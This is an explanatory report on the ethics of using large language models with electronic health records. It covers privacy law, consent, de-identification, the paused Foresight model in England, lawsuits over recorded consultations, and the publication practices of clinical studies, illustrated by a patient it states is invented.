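# Ethical risks of large language models in electronic health record research: bias, privacy and accountability

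## Patient records and the ways language models are used on them

An electronic health record (EHR) is a health provider's digital file on a patient. Hospitals and researchers now use large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT and Claude, to read these files, summarise them and predict what will happen to the patient. They also train new models on the files of millions of people. The ethical risks mostly concern bias, privacy and accountability. A model may work less well for some groups of patients, it may expose what a patient told a doctor in confidence, and when it contributes to a harmful decision, it can be hard to say who is responsible. The size of each risk depends a good deal on what the record contains and how it is used.

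### What a record contains

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) report in *A scoping review of using Large Language Models (LLMs)* that hospital adoption of digital records in the United States rose from 6.6% in 2009 to 81.2% in 2019. They attribute the rise partly to a 2009 federal law, the HITECH Act.

Part of each record is structured, with entries in a fixed format. Diagnoses carry codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), and other code systems cover procedures, laboratory tests and drugs. Test results, prescriptions, vital signs and basic facts such as age, sex and race are also structured. The rest is free text, such as progress notes, discharge summaries, surgical notes and radiology reports. These clinical notes contain much that the codes leave out, including symptoms in the patient's own words, the clinician's reasoning, family circumstances and the patient's wishes.

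An invented patient shows the difference. Ruth Calloway does not exist, and neither does her town. Her structured record lists a Black woman aged 61, the ICD code E11.22 (type 2 diabetes with diabetic kidney disease), an active order for the diabetes drug metformin, and an HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, of 8.4%. Her latest note reads:

> 14 March 2025. Ruth Calloway, 61, retired ferry engineer, lives alone in Port Ellery. Two weeks of chest tightness on stairs, settles with rest. T2DM with kidney disease. Noncompliant with metformin, says it makes her sick. Low mood since husband died in the harbour fire in November. Penicillin: rash. Plan: ECG today, refer cardiology, repeat HbA1c in 3 months. Dr L. Brandt

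Someone with only the structured fields would conclude that Calloway takes metformin. The note shows that she stopped and why. It also mentions her name, her town, an unusual job and a death the local newspaper would have covered.

Mismatches like this are common because hospitals built these systems to deliver care and to get paid. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023) report in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* that trained staff at one Boston hospital read the signed notes after the fact and assign up to 39 billable diagnosis codes to each stay. The billing department has little reason to rank the codes by medical importance, so their order is a poor guide to what was wrong with the patient. Li and colleagues add that a code may misstate a patient's current condition, since early diagnoses are often uncertain and coding habits differ between institutions.

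*Building Patient Journeys in Hebrew* (2025), which presents a Hebrew clinical model, reports that clinicians who see a patient repeatedly often copy the previous visit's note and edit it. An outdated statement can therefore reappear in many notes, and a model that reads them all may treat the repetition as confirmation.

### MIMIC, HIPAA and the GDPR

A large share of the published research uses one database, the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care (MIMIC), which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) builds from the records of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) describes the current release, which covers 364,627 people who came to the emergency department or an intensive care unit between 2008 and 2022, with 546,028 hospitalisations. Discharge summaries and radiology reports are in a separate dataset that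 researchers can link to these records. The hospital's ethics board waived patient consent, and the database's developers removed identifiers and shifted all dates before release. MIT gives access to researchers who complete a course in human-subjects research and sign a data use agreement. Few collections of real notes are this easy to obtain, which is why so many results about language models and records describe emergency and intensive-care patients at a single American hospital.

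The US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) governs protected health information (PHI), meaning health information that can be linked to a person, but only when certain organizations hold it. As *From Algorithm to Exam Room* explains, a provider that bills electronically falls under the law directly. A software developer usually does not, but it becomes a "business associate" once it receives PHI to perform a task for the provider, such as data analysis. The two then need a contract. HIPAA limits the use and disclosure of PHI, requires security measures and makes providers report breaches. Data that a hospital has de-identified to the legal standard may no longer be subject to HIPAA.

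The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data regardless of who holds it. According to *A systematic review of ethical considerations of large language models in healthcare* (Fareed, Fatima and colleagues, 2025), it requires a lawful basis, such as consent, for each use. It also limits the purpose and storage of data and gives individuals the right to see, correct and erase their data. Text that could still be used to identify the patient remains personal data under the GDPR, according to *Ethical Considerations for Machine Learning Research Using Free-Text Electronic Medical Records* (2025), a review of 19 studies. Notes that fall outside HIPAA in the United States can therefore still be subject to the GDPR in the EU.

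### Prompting a model with a record

A language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts well across a very large body of writing. The trained model can answer a question, summarise a document or draft a letter by producing one token after another.

The simplest way to use a language model on a patient record is to put the record into the prompt. For example, a researcher pastes in Calloway's note and asks whether she takes metformin. In newer systems, the software fetches the material itself. Masayoshi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025), in *EHR-MCP*, connected OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to the record database of Keio University Hospital in Tokyo and gave it six tasks from the infection control team's daily work. The model chose which database queries to run. It was nearly perfect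 on simple retrieval but had trouble with the more complex tasks. Duke University's health system runs a similar tool, Scout, which answers a practitioner's question about one patient and links each claim to its place in the record. The Duke team's paper, *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026), names Stanford's ChatEHR as the closest published equivalent.

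A hospital can install an open model on its own machines and keep patient data in-house, whereas using a hosted model means sending the text of the record to an outside company's servers. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested the first arrangement and found that several open models retrieved patient information accurately, though some of the errors were clinically significant.

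Prompting does not change a model's weights, so the model itself retains nothing about Calloway after it answers. But the service that hosts the model may store prompts and answers, let employees review them, or later use them as training data. PhysioNet, the repository that distributes MIMIC, warns in its notice *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) that many services keep data by default and that even a promise of "zero data retention" may not cover internal logging and caching. PhysioNet strongly recommends local models. Its guidance on hosted models is a little unclear, because the notice first says that the data use agreement prohibits sending the data through outside interfaces, then lists the conditions to check for anyone who does so.

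Hospitals handle the same problem with contracts and lists of approved tools. Columbia University's medical centre, CUIMC, lets clinicians enter identifiable patient information only into products it has cleared for sensitive data, including its own edition of ChatGPT and certain Microsoft Copilot products. Such lists may get harder to maintain. Landi (2026) reports in *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps* that Epic, a large American vendor of record systems, now lets its AI agents look up information and carry out tasks in other companies' software. Hospitals can therefore no longer tell which companies handle the data just by knowing who hosts the model.

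### Training a general model further on notes

Hospital notes are full of abbreviations and half-sentences, and a model trained on few of them processes them poorly. Developers can fine-tune an existing model by continuing its training on notes. The Hebrew project used about five million records, or roughly half a billion words, from a hospital's internal medicine departments and emergency rooms. Fine-tuning can also teach a model a specific task. In *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026), the developers used patients' histories from MIMIC-III, an older edition of the database, and split each one at a chosen moment. They wrote questions that the later notes answered, and trained a model to answer them from the earlier notes alone.

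To train a language model on patient notes, someone copies a large body of them from the record system to the computers that do the training, either inside the hospital or in a rented data centre. Training produces a new set of weights, which every note alters slightly. The holder of the copied notes can delete them afterwards, but this does not undo their effect on the weights, which are a file that people can share or publish like any other.

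The concern is memorisation, where a model retains specific training content as opposed to general patterns. As a precaution, Johnson and colleagues say that anyone who trains a model on MIMIC should treat the model as containing sensitive information and share it only under the same agreement as the data.

### Training a model on coded histories

An EHR foundation model is trained on medical events instead of ordinary language. Its developers turn each patient's structured record into a sequence of events and train the model from scratch to predict the next one. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes Comet, a family of these models built at Epic and Microsoft. Comet uses the design of Alibaba's Qwen2, an ordinary language model, but none of its weights.

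In Comet's scheme, Calloway's history starts with tokens for sex, race and age. Her diagnosis, E11.22, becomes two tokens, one for the category (E11) and one for the detail (22). Her metformin order, whose drug code is A10BA02, becomes three. Her HbA1c result becomes two, one for the test and one for the decile her value falls in. Further tokens mark the time between events. Comet excludes free text, so the model's input includes the metformin order but not what the note says about whether she takes the drug or about her husband.

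To make a prediction, researchers give the model a patient's history and have it generate many possible continuations. If 9 of 60 simulated futures include a recorded death within a year, the estimated risk is 15%. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest version. Its dataset covers 191 million patients, 49 million of them children. The developers trained the model on 172 million patients and kept the rest for testing. For readmission within 30 days of discharge, the model scored 0.799 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk. A conventional model trained only for that task scored 0.719.

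These results come from old records, which are incomplete. A death at home may never reach the hospital's system, for example, so the model predicts documented deaths, which are fewer than actual deaths. Nagarathnam and colleagues say their retrospective results alone do not establish that the simulations give calibrated risks for individuals, and that gaps remain before routine clinical use.

The data for these models comes from Cosmos, a pool of de-identified records contributed by Epic's customers. By August 2025 it held records of more than 300 million patients from 310 health systems. Cosmos combines different hospitals' records of the same person into one history, which is more detailed and more useful than any single hospital's file. Both the pool and the model weights remain after training. Only organisations that contribute data can access Cosmos, and since February 2026 their researchers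 have also been able to use the models.

The boundary between this approach and fine-tuning is already blurring. *EHRAdapt* (2026) describes a model trained first on ordinary text and then on the coded histories of about four million Kaiser Permanente patients in Northern California.

### What researchers use them for, and how the tools reach the clinic

Language models can help researchers find participants for a study. Researchers recruiting people with diabetic kidney disease for a heart drug trial could find Calloway's diabetes in her codes, but they would need the note to find her chest tightness. Models can also extract information from such notes into tables, with a row recording that she stopped metformin because of nausea. They can summarise years of notes in a page, and estimate who will fall ill, return to hospital or die.

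Researchers also generate synthetic records, which describe artificial patients whose histories follow the patterns of real ones, hoping to share data without exposing anyone. Waxler and colleagues cite CEHR-GPT, an early model of coded histories whose synthetic data kept the complex patterns of the originals. Synthetic records protect privacy less than they might seem to, because the model that generates them learned from real patients' records.

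A research tool can become a clinical one with very little change to the software. In a study, the researcher cuts off the record at a past date, uses the model to predict what comes next and checks the prediction against what happened. In a clinic, the record runs up to the present, and a doctor reads the prediction before anyone can check it. Cosmos data already reaches clinicians through Epic features such as Look-Alikes and Best Care Choices for My Patient, although these are separate from the Curiosity models.

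Tools that read and summarise records have come into use fastest. Hughes (2026), in *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool*, reports that Ochsner Health in Louisiana was the first to go live with an Epic product that draws insights from patient records for office visits. Duke's study of Scout covers who adopted the tool, what they used it for and its computing cost. The study did not retest the tool's accuracy or examine patient outcomes.

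Language models also add to patient records. Many clinics now use software that records the consultation and drafts the note, which can then end up in another model's training data. *AI in Healthcare*, a briefing from the Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute, points out that these systems generate data that is valuable for research and commerce, and that patients may not learn enough about the recording beforehand to give informed consent.

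### Which concerns the literature raises most

In a 2025 review, Fareed and colleagues searched for peer-reviewed work on the ethics of language models in healthcare and kept 27 papers out of 316 records. Bias and fairness was the main concern in seven papers. Safety and reliability, transparency, and legal accountability were each the main concern in four, and privacy and security in three.

These counts are a poor guide to which dangers are most serious. The reviewers admitted only open-access papers in English, 16 of the 27 came from a single computer science library, and the subject was healthcare in general, including chatbots for mental health and tests of medical knowledge that involve no patient records. With so few papers, two or three more would change the order. Privacy probably matters more for records than its three papers suggest, since a chatbot that answers exam questions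 has no patient data to reveal.

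## Permission to use patient records, and who oversees it

Ruth Calloway, the invented patient who stopped taking her metformin, could have her records in a model's training data without having agreed to it. In most cases nobody would have had to ask her, because American and European law both let researchers use records without consent. The legal routes differ in what researchers have to prove and how much patients are told.

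### Consent and the ethics board's waiver

The most direct way to get permission is to ask the patient. An American hospital that releases identifiable records for research normally needs a signed authorisation under HIPAA. The form describes the information, who will receive it and why, and how the patient can revoke the authorisation. Federally funded research on identifiable people also needs informed consent under separate regulations called the Common Rule. An ethics board, known in the United States as an institutional review board, examines the study and the consent form before work starts.

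Researchers can feasibly ask every participant for consent in a trial of 300 people, but this is much harder for a model trained on ten years of a hospital's notes, because many of the patients have moved away or died. The review board can waive consent if the researcher shows that the study poses no more than minimal risk, that it could not practicably go ahead otherwise, that it needs the data in identifiable form, and that the waiver will not harm the patients' rights or welfare. HIPAA has a similar test for waiving authorisation, and also requires a plan to protect the identifiers and destroy them as early as possible. The MIMIC database includes patients' records under a waiver of consent. Patients are usually not told about these studies, although the Common Rule requires researchers to inform them afterwards where appropriate.

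Minimal risk is harder to judge for a language model than for a table of averages, because the board must consider who will hold the weights and what someone could extract from them. Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models*, argue that legislators designed HIPAA and the GDPR to address risks from handling data directly, such as collecting and disclosing it. Neither law gives a board much guidance on models that reveal information learned in training.

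### De-identified data and vendor contracts

If a hospital de-identifies its records before sharing them for research, it needs neither an authorisation nor a waiver, because HIPAA no longer covers the data. Hospitals usually use the Safe Harbor method, which requires them to remove 18 categories of identifier and have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. Alternatively, a qualified expert can document that the risk of identification is very small. The Common Rule usually doesn't apply either, since it covers only information that researchers can readily tie to a person. The study may therefore need neither ethics board review nor patient consent. Under HIPAA, Calloway would have no right to be told about the study or to object to it.

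The "no actual knowledge" condition could become important for models. If someone shows that a model trained on Safe Harbor data reproduces patient information, the hospital then arguably has knowledge that undoes the exemption. Tonekaboni and colleagues raise this possibility and say the law on it is uncertain.

A hospital can also send identifiable records to a software company under a business associate contract. If the contract allows it, the company may de-identify the records and keep the de-identified copies for its own purposes, including product development. Calloway has no part in negotiating the contract. She gets the hospital's standard privacy notice, which explains in general terms that the hospital shares information for treatment, payment and its own operations, but doesn't name the companies that hold her notes.

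### The GDPR and the European Health Data Space

The GDPR requires anyone who uses health data to have a lawful basis and to meet an exception to its ban on processing such data. Consent can satisfy both requirements. A university hospital will often rely instead on its public-interest task as the lawful basis and on scientific research as the exception. The research exception applies only where EU or national law provides for it and there are safeguards for the patients.

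A common safeguard is pseudonymisation, which replaces names and numbers with a code while keeping each patient's entries linked. As Tonekaboni and colleagues explain, pseudonymised data generally still fall under the GDPR, so the duties of purpose limitation, security and data minimisation continue through training and deployment. Researchers must also inform patients unless this would take disproportionate effort. They can often argue that it would for a database of millions of patients, in which case a notice on a website may be the only information available to patients.

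The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation that entered into force in March 2025, will add a common route to permission across the EU. From March 2029, researchers and companies will be able to apply to a national body for a permit to use most kinds of health record. The permitted purposes include training and testing algorithms. Permit holders will work inside a secure computing environment and may take out only non-personal data, so they can take out a trained model only if it does not count as personal data.

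Secondary use (research and other uses beyond a patient's own care) does not require the patient's consent, but patients can opt out at any time without giving a reason, and can change their minds later. However, member states may let certain public-interest projects use the data of people who have opted out, and opting out does not affect permits already granted. If Calloway lived in Lyon and opted out in June 2030, a developer who had obtained a permit in May could still train on her record.

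### When the purpose changes

Purpose drift occurs when data that patients agreed to share for one use later serves another. Tonekaboni and colleagues describe a scenario in which patients consent to clinical research, and someone later uses their data to train a general-purpose AI system without asking them again. This can happen without anyone plainly breaking a promise. For example, a hospital might give notes to a research database, a university team might fine-tune a model on them and publish the weights, and a company might build a product on that model. Each of them can point to a permission from the step before, although no patient agreed to the product.

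The GDPR's purpose limitation rule is supposed to prevent data collected for one purpose from being reused for an incompatible one. However, it treats further scientific research as compatible with the original purpose if the required safeguards are in place. It's not always clear where research ends and product development begins. In the United States, HIPAA sets no purpose limit on de-identified data, so any restriction has to come from a contract or another law.

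Withdrawing consent has little effect on a model that has already been trained. Under the GDPR, withdrawal stops future processing but leaves earlier processing lawful. Under HIPAA, revoking an authorisation similarly doesn't invalidate what the hospital did before the revocation. Deleting Calloway's record would not remove its effect on the model's weights, and no part of the weights file holds only her information. The reliable remedy is to retrain the model without her record, but few developers of a large commercial model would do that for one patient.

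### What NHS England approved for Foresight

The best-documented dispute over purpose concerns Foresight, an EHR foundation model that researchers at University College London and King's College London trained on national records. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* describes de-identified data on about 57 million people, with more than 10 billion events between November 2018 and December 2023. NHS England kept the data and the model inside its Secure Data Environment. Ellershaw (2025), one of the researchers, reports in *Foresight* that the model has 243 million parameters (weights), uses the design of Meta's Llama without its trained weights, and took four days to train on eight Nvidia chips.

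The general practice (GP) data caused the trouble. Each practice in England is legally the data controller for its patients' records, meaning that it decides how to share them and is responsible for that decision (Ali, 2026, *Data sovereignty and stewardship*). In 2020 the practices supplied coded records for pandemic research. *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint by the privacy campaign group medConfidential, says that this collection covers the entire coded GP history of every patient in England who had not opted out of sharing it, and that it was for Covid purposes only.

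Foresight's access to the data came under an umbrella agreement for a programme on cardiovascular disease and Covid, led by the charity Health Data Research UK (HDR UK). Merron (2025), a health minister, described the checks in *NHS*, a written answer to Parliament. An independent advisory group reviewed the agreement eight times between June 2020 and November 2022. A professional advisory group, which includes GP representatives, gave advice in June 2020 and July 2021. Individual projects then needed approval from the programme's board and from an NHS England representative who sat on it.

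HDR UK's *CCU078*, the project's entry in a public register, gives a start date of 3 December 2023 and an approval date of 22 December. Every review Merron lists had taken place more than a year earlier. The outside advisers had therefore examined a Covid research programme, and only its board had examined the plan to train a generative model.

The plan was broad. Its title and summary refer to the pandemic, and the proposed uses include predicting who would fall ill with Covid. But in the summary the researchers also promised "a single model for all diseases in all individuals", and mentioned screening for disease and simulating clinical trials. The register lists 29 datasets that the project accessed, including maternity and mental health records, although Ellershaw's slides put the number at eight. The researchers planned to test the model on direct and indirect effects of Covid, covering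 the risk of about 1,500 diseases. Almost any illness in those years could arguably be called an indirect effect of the pandemic, so the Covid restriction may not have ruled out much.

### The objections to Foresight, and where it stands

GP leaders objected soon after the project was publicised in May 2025. Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* reports that the British Medical Association (BMA) and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) had not known that pandemic GP data was being used to train an AI model. Their joint committee asked NHS England to stop processing the data and to refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. RCGP (2025) stressed that GPs, as data controllers, had to be sure that nobody was using the data beyond its scope. NHS England agreed to pause the project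 while its data protection officer carried out a review.

medConfidential went further in its complaint to the ICO that July. NHS England's published procedure promised an extra review by the professional advisory group whenever an application included GP data. The campaigners searched the public minutes and found no sign that Foresight had been through it. They also pointed out that NHS England's register of data uses ruled out sub-licensing, which made it odd for HDR UK's board to be deciding who could use the data.

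The two sides mostly agree about what happened but disagree about whether approval of the umbrella agreement was enough. NHS England's later conduct favours the critics on that question. According to medConfidential's account of the minutes, NHS England ended the delegated approval process in June 2025 and sent the pending projects to its main advisory group, which declined to support most of them. medConfidential is hostile to HDR UK, which its complaint compares to pandemic profiteers, but the minutes it relies on are public.

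NHS England's defence rests mainly on security. Only approved researchers can access the data, and the industry partners, Amazon Web Services and Databricks, supply computing power without seeing the data, the model or its outputs. The researchers also stress that they restricted their work to Covid. These measures protect against a leak and make Foresight much safer than a model with public weights, but they don't answer the GPs' complaint, which was about what the data was for. NHS England says the research team hopes next to add clinicians' notes and move beyond Covid-related research.

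Another defence, from an NHS England spokesperson quoted by DESIblitz, was that the GDPR would not cover the training data because it was anonymised. This is hard to reconcile with the regulator's guidance that pseudonymised data is still personal data, and with a remark by Michael Chapman, NHS England's director of data access. ZME Science quotes him as saying that it is "very hard with rich health data to give 100 per cent certainty" that nobody could identify a person in it.

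The claim also affected patients' choices. People who had refused to share their GP records had only partly opted out, because the refusal did not cover hospital visits, vaccination records or national registries. The team could still remove someone from this model by retraining it without their records, which would take about four days on eight chips, although ZME Science says removal after training is impossible. The team would need permission to use the data again.

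As of late 2026, Foresight remains on hold. The ICO has published little about it, and its *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) shows that it withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England when someone requested it. NHS England's *AGD minutes* (2025) record a verbal update on Foresight in a confidential session in August 2025. The fullest account of the outcome again comes from campaigners. medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study* reports that the ICO found that NHS England, not HDR UK, was the data controller, and that it accepted NHS England's view of Foresight as a Covid project.

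The researchers published a preprint in August 2026. In the passage medConfidential quotes, they say they had trained several versions, including one on the full dataset, and had begun evaluating them when NHS England paused access. They had not yet asked to take the predictions out of the secure environment. medConfidential argues that the preprint also contradicts what HDR UK told the regulator, because it directs anyone who wants the data to an HDR UK address. That seems weak evidence by itself, since an organisation can handle enquiries without making the decisions. The campaigners' stronger point is that Foresight has still not gone to the advisory group for approval.

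The government has changed the rules on the GP data. MediFormatica reported in November 2025 that the health department planned to open the pandemic records to other research, despite doctors' concerns, through a direction called "GP Data for Consented Research". medConfidential says the direction came into effect in 2026. As its name suggests, it is meant for studies whose participants agreed to take part, so it does not obviously cover a model trained on everyone's records.

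GPs have some power to resist sharing patient data. In a dispute over the 2026/27 contract, the BMA told practices to stop honouring voluntary agreements to share data for purposes other than care. A Health Bill introduced in May 2026 would create a single patient record that combines GP and hospital files. Ali, a GP trainee, fears that this would move control of the records from clinicians to politicians.

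### The lawsuits over recorded visits

Consent is at issue in two US class actions reported in November 2026. Both concern Abridge, a company whose software records consultations and drafts the clinical notes.

The first lawsuit is against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio. Van Alstin reports in *Children’s hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* that the plaintiffs allege recordings of visits went to Abridge's servers, where the company used them to improve its products. They say the hospital did not get proper consent from parents and in some cases did not mention the training of AI models. The parent who brought the case has two children who received care there, including mental health care, and claims that nobody mentioned the recording. The plaintiffs want the court to bar the hospital from using the software and to award damages.

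The hospital says it strongly disputes the allegations and uses secure, HIPAA-compliant technology. Both sides could be partly right. HIPAA lets a hospital share patient information with a contractor without asking the patient, so complying with HIPAA would not show that the parents knew about the recording or agreed to the training. What Abridge was allowed to do with the recordings depends a good deal on its contract with the hospital.

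The second suit, filed in Pittsburgh, involves Allegheny Health Network and Highmark Health and relies on a different kind of law. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) reports the claim that healthcare providers' use of AI violates Pennsylvania's wiretapping law. The state generally requires everyone in a private conversation to agree to a recording, a stricter test than HIPAA's. Neither case has established that Abridge or the hospitals did anything wrong.

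### Johns Hopkins and Weill Cornell

An ethics board or a contract can only control the uses that somebody submits for approval. In October 2026, Johns Hopkins notified 3,182 patients that a worker had uploaded patient data to an AI tool that the institution had not approved (Diaz, 2026, *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data*). The institution investigated and offered credit monitoring, which is the usual response to a breach. Credit monitoring helps against identity theft, but it doesn't remove a diagnosis that a software company may now have on its servers.

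Weill Cornell Medicine in New York disclosed a similar failure a few days later, this time in research. Stempniak reports in *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says* that unnamed people entered patient information into AI tools without the patients' permission and against the institution's privacy policies. Weill Cornell found out on 6 September and published a notice on 5 November. The information included diagnoses, treatment plans, dates of service, medical record numbers and the numbers that identify each scan. The institution emphasised that the information did not include names, addresses or Social Security numbers.

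The data did not include names, which is some comfort, but it was far from de-identified. Medical record numbers and exact dates of service are both on the Safe Harbor list of identifiers that a hospital has to remove. Weill Cornell says it found no sign of unauthorised access or misuse. It suspended the research, asked for all the data involved to be deleted and gave staff more training.

In both incidents, people who apparently had legitimate access to the records put them into the wrong software. A list of approved tools won't prevent this unless the hospital can also block or detect unapproved ones.

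### Data use agreements

Hospitals and databases usually share records with outside researchers under a data use agreement, a contract that states what the recipients may do with the data and who may see it. HIPAA requires one for a "limited data set", which lacks names and other direct identifiers but may keep dates and postcodes. The recipients promise not to identify or contact anyone, to report any use the agreement does not allow, and to hold their own contractors to the same terms.

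Researchers wrote most of these agreements with people in mind, and a hosted language model doesn't fit them neatly. Someone who signs PhysioNet's agreement for MIMIC promises not to share the data with anyone else. Pasting a discharge summary into a chatbot sends it to another company, even if no employee there ever reads it, which is why PhysioNet warns about hosted models. A student who would never email the file to a friend might not realise that pasting it into a chatbot is the same kind of disclosure.

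The agreements also have to cover models trained on the data. Under a 2025 notice from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), approved researchers may use controlled-access human genomic data, which often comes with clinical information, to develop generative models. They may not share those models or their parameters outside the approved project, or keep them after it closes. MIMIC's developers are slightly less strict and let researchers share a trained model under the same agreement as the data. Foresight's arrangement is the strictest of the three because the model cannot leave NHS England's systems.

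All three treat the weights as if they might contain patient records. This is a sensible precaution, but other groups cannot easily test a model they are not allowed to have.

Agreements that let researchers download data are hard to enforce, because the database's owner cannot see what happens on a researcher's laptop and depends largely on people reporting themselves. A secure environment such as NHS England's uses technical controls to prevent most unauthorised copying, but the Foresight dispute shows that people can still disagree about whether a project should be allowed to use the data. Tonekaboni and colleagues also note that an agreement does not replace statutory duties, and that permission to use data for research does not override the GDPR if a model's outputs turn out to be personal data.

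### What published studies report

Medical papers often do not explain how the researchers protected patient records. Huang, Tse and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Using Clinical Text in Pediatrics*, reviewed 40 studies that applied language models to children's clinical text. Thirty discussed privacy or ethics in some way, but 34 of the 40 (85%) did not report whether they had used a HIPAA-compliant model. Only two reported running a model locally or privately. OpenAI's GPT models were the most common, appearing in 29 studies.

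The 85% figure should be read with care because HIPAA is an American law, and 17 of the 40 studies came from other countries, where there was less reason to mention it. But even if all six studies that reported a compliant model were American, 17 of the 23 American studies did not report one. Readers can't tell whether these studies violated HIPAA, since a hospital may have had a suitable contract that the paper didn't mention. Huang and colleagues add that many studies relied on de-identification alone, and that frequent use of publicly hosted tools such as ChatGPT raises the risk.

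The studies also reported little about their patients. Two studies (5%) analysed results for subgroups, and one assessed the model for bias across groups of patients. Six gave the patients' race, and only three gave any measure of their socioeconomic status. In most of these studies, a model could have worked badly for poorer children without anyone noticing. No study reported involving parents or other outside stakeholders in its design or evaluation.

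Huang and colleagues recommend that researchers follow a reporting standard such as TRIPOD-LLM. An international group published this guideline in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 as a checklist of 19 main items, some of which apply only to certain kinds of study. Authors should report the exact model and version, where the data came from and how they prepared it, the prompts and settings, how they measured performance, and who judged the output. Details like these would let a reader work out whether patient text went to an outside company. But the checklist only covers what authors report, so a study can meet every item while using records in a way that patients would object to.

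### Whether researchers should have to ask

The argument for consent starts from the setting in which patients share information. Calloway told her doctor about her low mood to get help. If she later learns that the note went into a commercial model, she may say less next time, and her care may suffer. The BMA and RCGP made much the same argument about Foresight. Consent also gives researchers a reason to explain themselves, which they can easily neglect when nobody can refuse.

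The main scientific objection to requiring consent is that people who consent differ from people who don't. In 2004, Tu and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on a Canadian stroke registry in which nurses had to obtain each patient's consent. In the registry's second phase, only about half of the eligible patients took part, and 6.9% of them died in hospital, compared with 21.7% of those who did not enrol. A model trained only on the consenting patients would have badly underestimated the risk of dying in hospital after a stroke.

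Much of that gap probably came from patients who were too ill to be asked, or who died first, so it reflects the difficulty of asking more than refusal. A systematic review by Kho and colleagues, published in the *BMJ* in 2009, covered 17 studies that had sought consent to use medical records. About two thirds of patients agreed. Those who agreed often differed from the rest in age, sex, income or health, but not in a consistent direction, so people building models have no standard correction to apply.

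The British Heart Foundation, which supported Foresight, said that data on England's whole population would allow unbiased predictions for every demographic group. Wide coverage does help with small groups and rare diseases, but it does not guarantee unbiased predictions, because records can cover everyone and still be less accurate for some people than for others.

Surveys suggest that patients care a good deal about who gets their data. Kim and colleagues (*JAMA Network Open*, 2019) surveyed about 1,200 patients at two academic medical centres in California. Only 3.7% declined to share their data with researchers at their own institution, but 28.3% declined to share with other non-profit institutions and 47.4% with companies. These patients were already receiving care at a research hospital, so the general public may be more wary. A 2016 review of 25 qualitative studies by Aitken and colleagues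 also found broad support for research on health records, provided that it served the public and that people could trust those in charge. Patients with these views could accept MIMIC and still object to a company's reuse of the same notes.

Skipping consent can also damage the data. England's 2021 plan to collect GP records for general research collapsed within weeks of its launch, and more than a million people opted out of data sharing in about a month. Their absence skews later research, including studies they might have supported.

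For models that need millions of records, the accuracy lost by requiring each patient to opt in would probably outweigh the control gained. A workable opt-out seems a fair substitute, but only if patients hear about the use and somebody independent reviews each new purpose. Foresight's opt-out covered only part of the data, and its review predated the project. Another review would not have taken long. HDR UK's board took about a month on average to decide on a proposal, whereas the project's pause has now lasted a year and a half.

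## Removing names and other identifiers from clinical notes

A hospital that wants to share patient notes without asking each patient usually has to de-identify the notes first. In structured records, this mostly means deleting certain columns or making them less precise. Notes are harder because a name or date can appear anywhere in a sentence, and a large archive holds too many notes to check by hand. Hospitals therefore rely on software, which misses some identifiers and deletes some medical information by mistake.

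### The two HIPAA standards

eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* gives the full Safe Harbor list. It includes names, phone numbers, email addresses, record numbers, full-face photographs and any place smaller than a state. The hospital may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. It may keep only the year of a date and must group all ages over 89 together. The list also includes any other unique number, characteristic or code, and it covers identifiers of the patient's relatives, employers and household members.

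In Ruth Calloway's note, the hospital would have to remove her name, her town, the day and month of the visit, and the month her husband died. It could keep her age. It could also keep Dr Brandt's name, because HHS, the US health department, says the rule does not require hospitals to remove clinicians' names.

The rule is less clear about her job on the ferries and the harbour fire, since the list mentions neither occupations nor news events. HHS gives a revealing occupation and a widely reported birth as examples of details that can leave a hospital with actual knowledge that someone could identify the patient. But it defines actual knowledge narrowly, as clear and direct knowledge about the data in question, so having read studies about re-identification is not enough. A hospital that never noticed the harbour fire could arguably meet the standard even if the fire stayed in the note.

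Under the other standard, Expert Determination, a statistical expert judges how likely the expected recipient is to be able to identify a patient from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. The rule allows a "very small" risk, but HHS doesn't define this as a number or require the expert to have a particular qualification. An expert can let a hospital keep details that Safe Harbor forbids, such as exact dates. Some experts put a time limit on their approval because identification gets easier as more data becomes available. HHS accepts that under both standards, some risk remains that someone could identify a patient from the details left in.

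### Finding identifiers and replacing them

The oldest detection method uses rules. A pattern can catch anything shaped like a phone number, and a dictionary can catch common surnames. Another method uses a trained recogniser, usually a small language model such as BERT that developers have fine-tuned on notes with the identifiers marked. It labels each word using the words around it, so it can learn that a surname usually follows "Dr". A large language model can find identifiers from a prompt that describes them. It can either rewrite the whole note without the identifiers or list them for other software to remove. Listing seems safer, because the software can ignore anything on the list that does not appear in the note, and the model cannot reword the rest.

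The software then either deletes each identifier, usually leaving a blank or a label, or replaces it with a realistic substitute (a surrogate). HIPAA allows both, according to the Network for Public Health Law (2020). With surrogates, Calloway's note might begin: "6 April 2025. Marian Holt, 61, retired ferry engineer, lives alone in Easton Bay."

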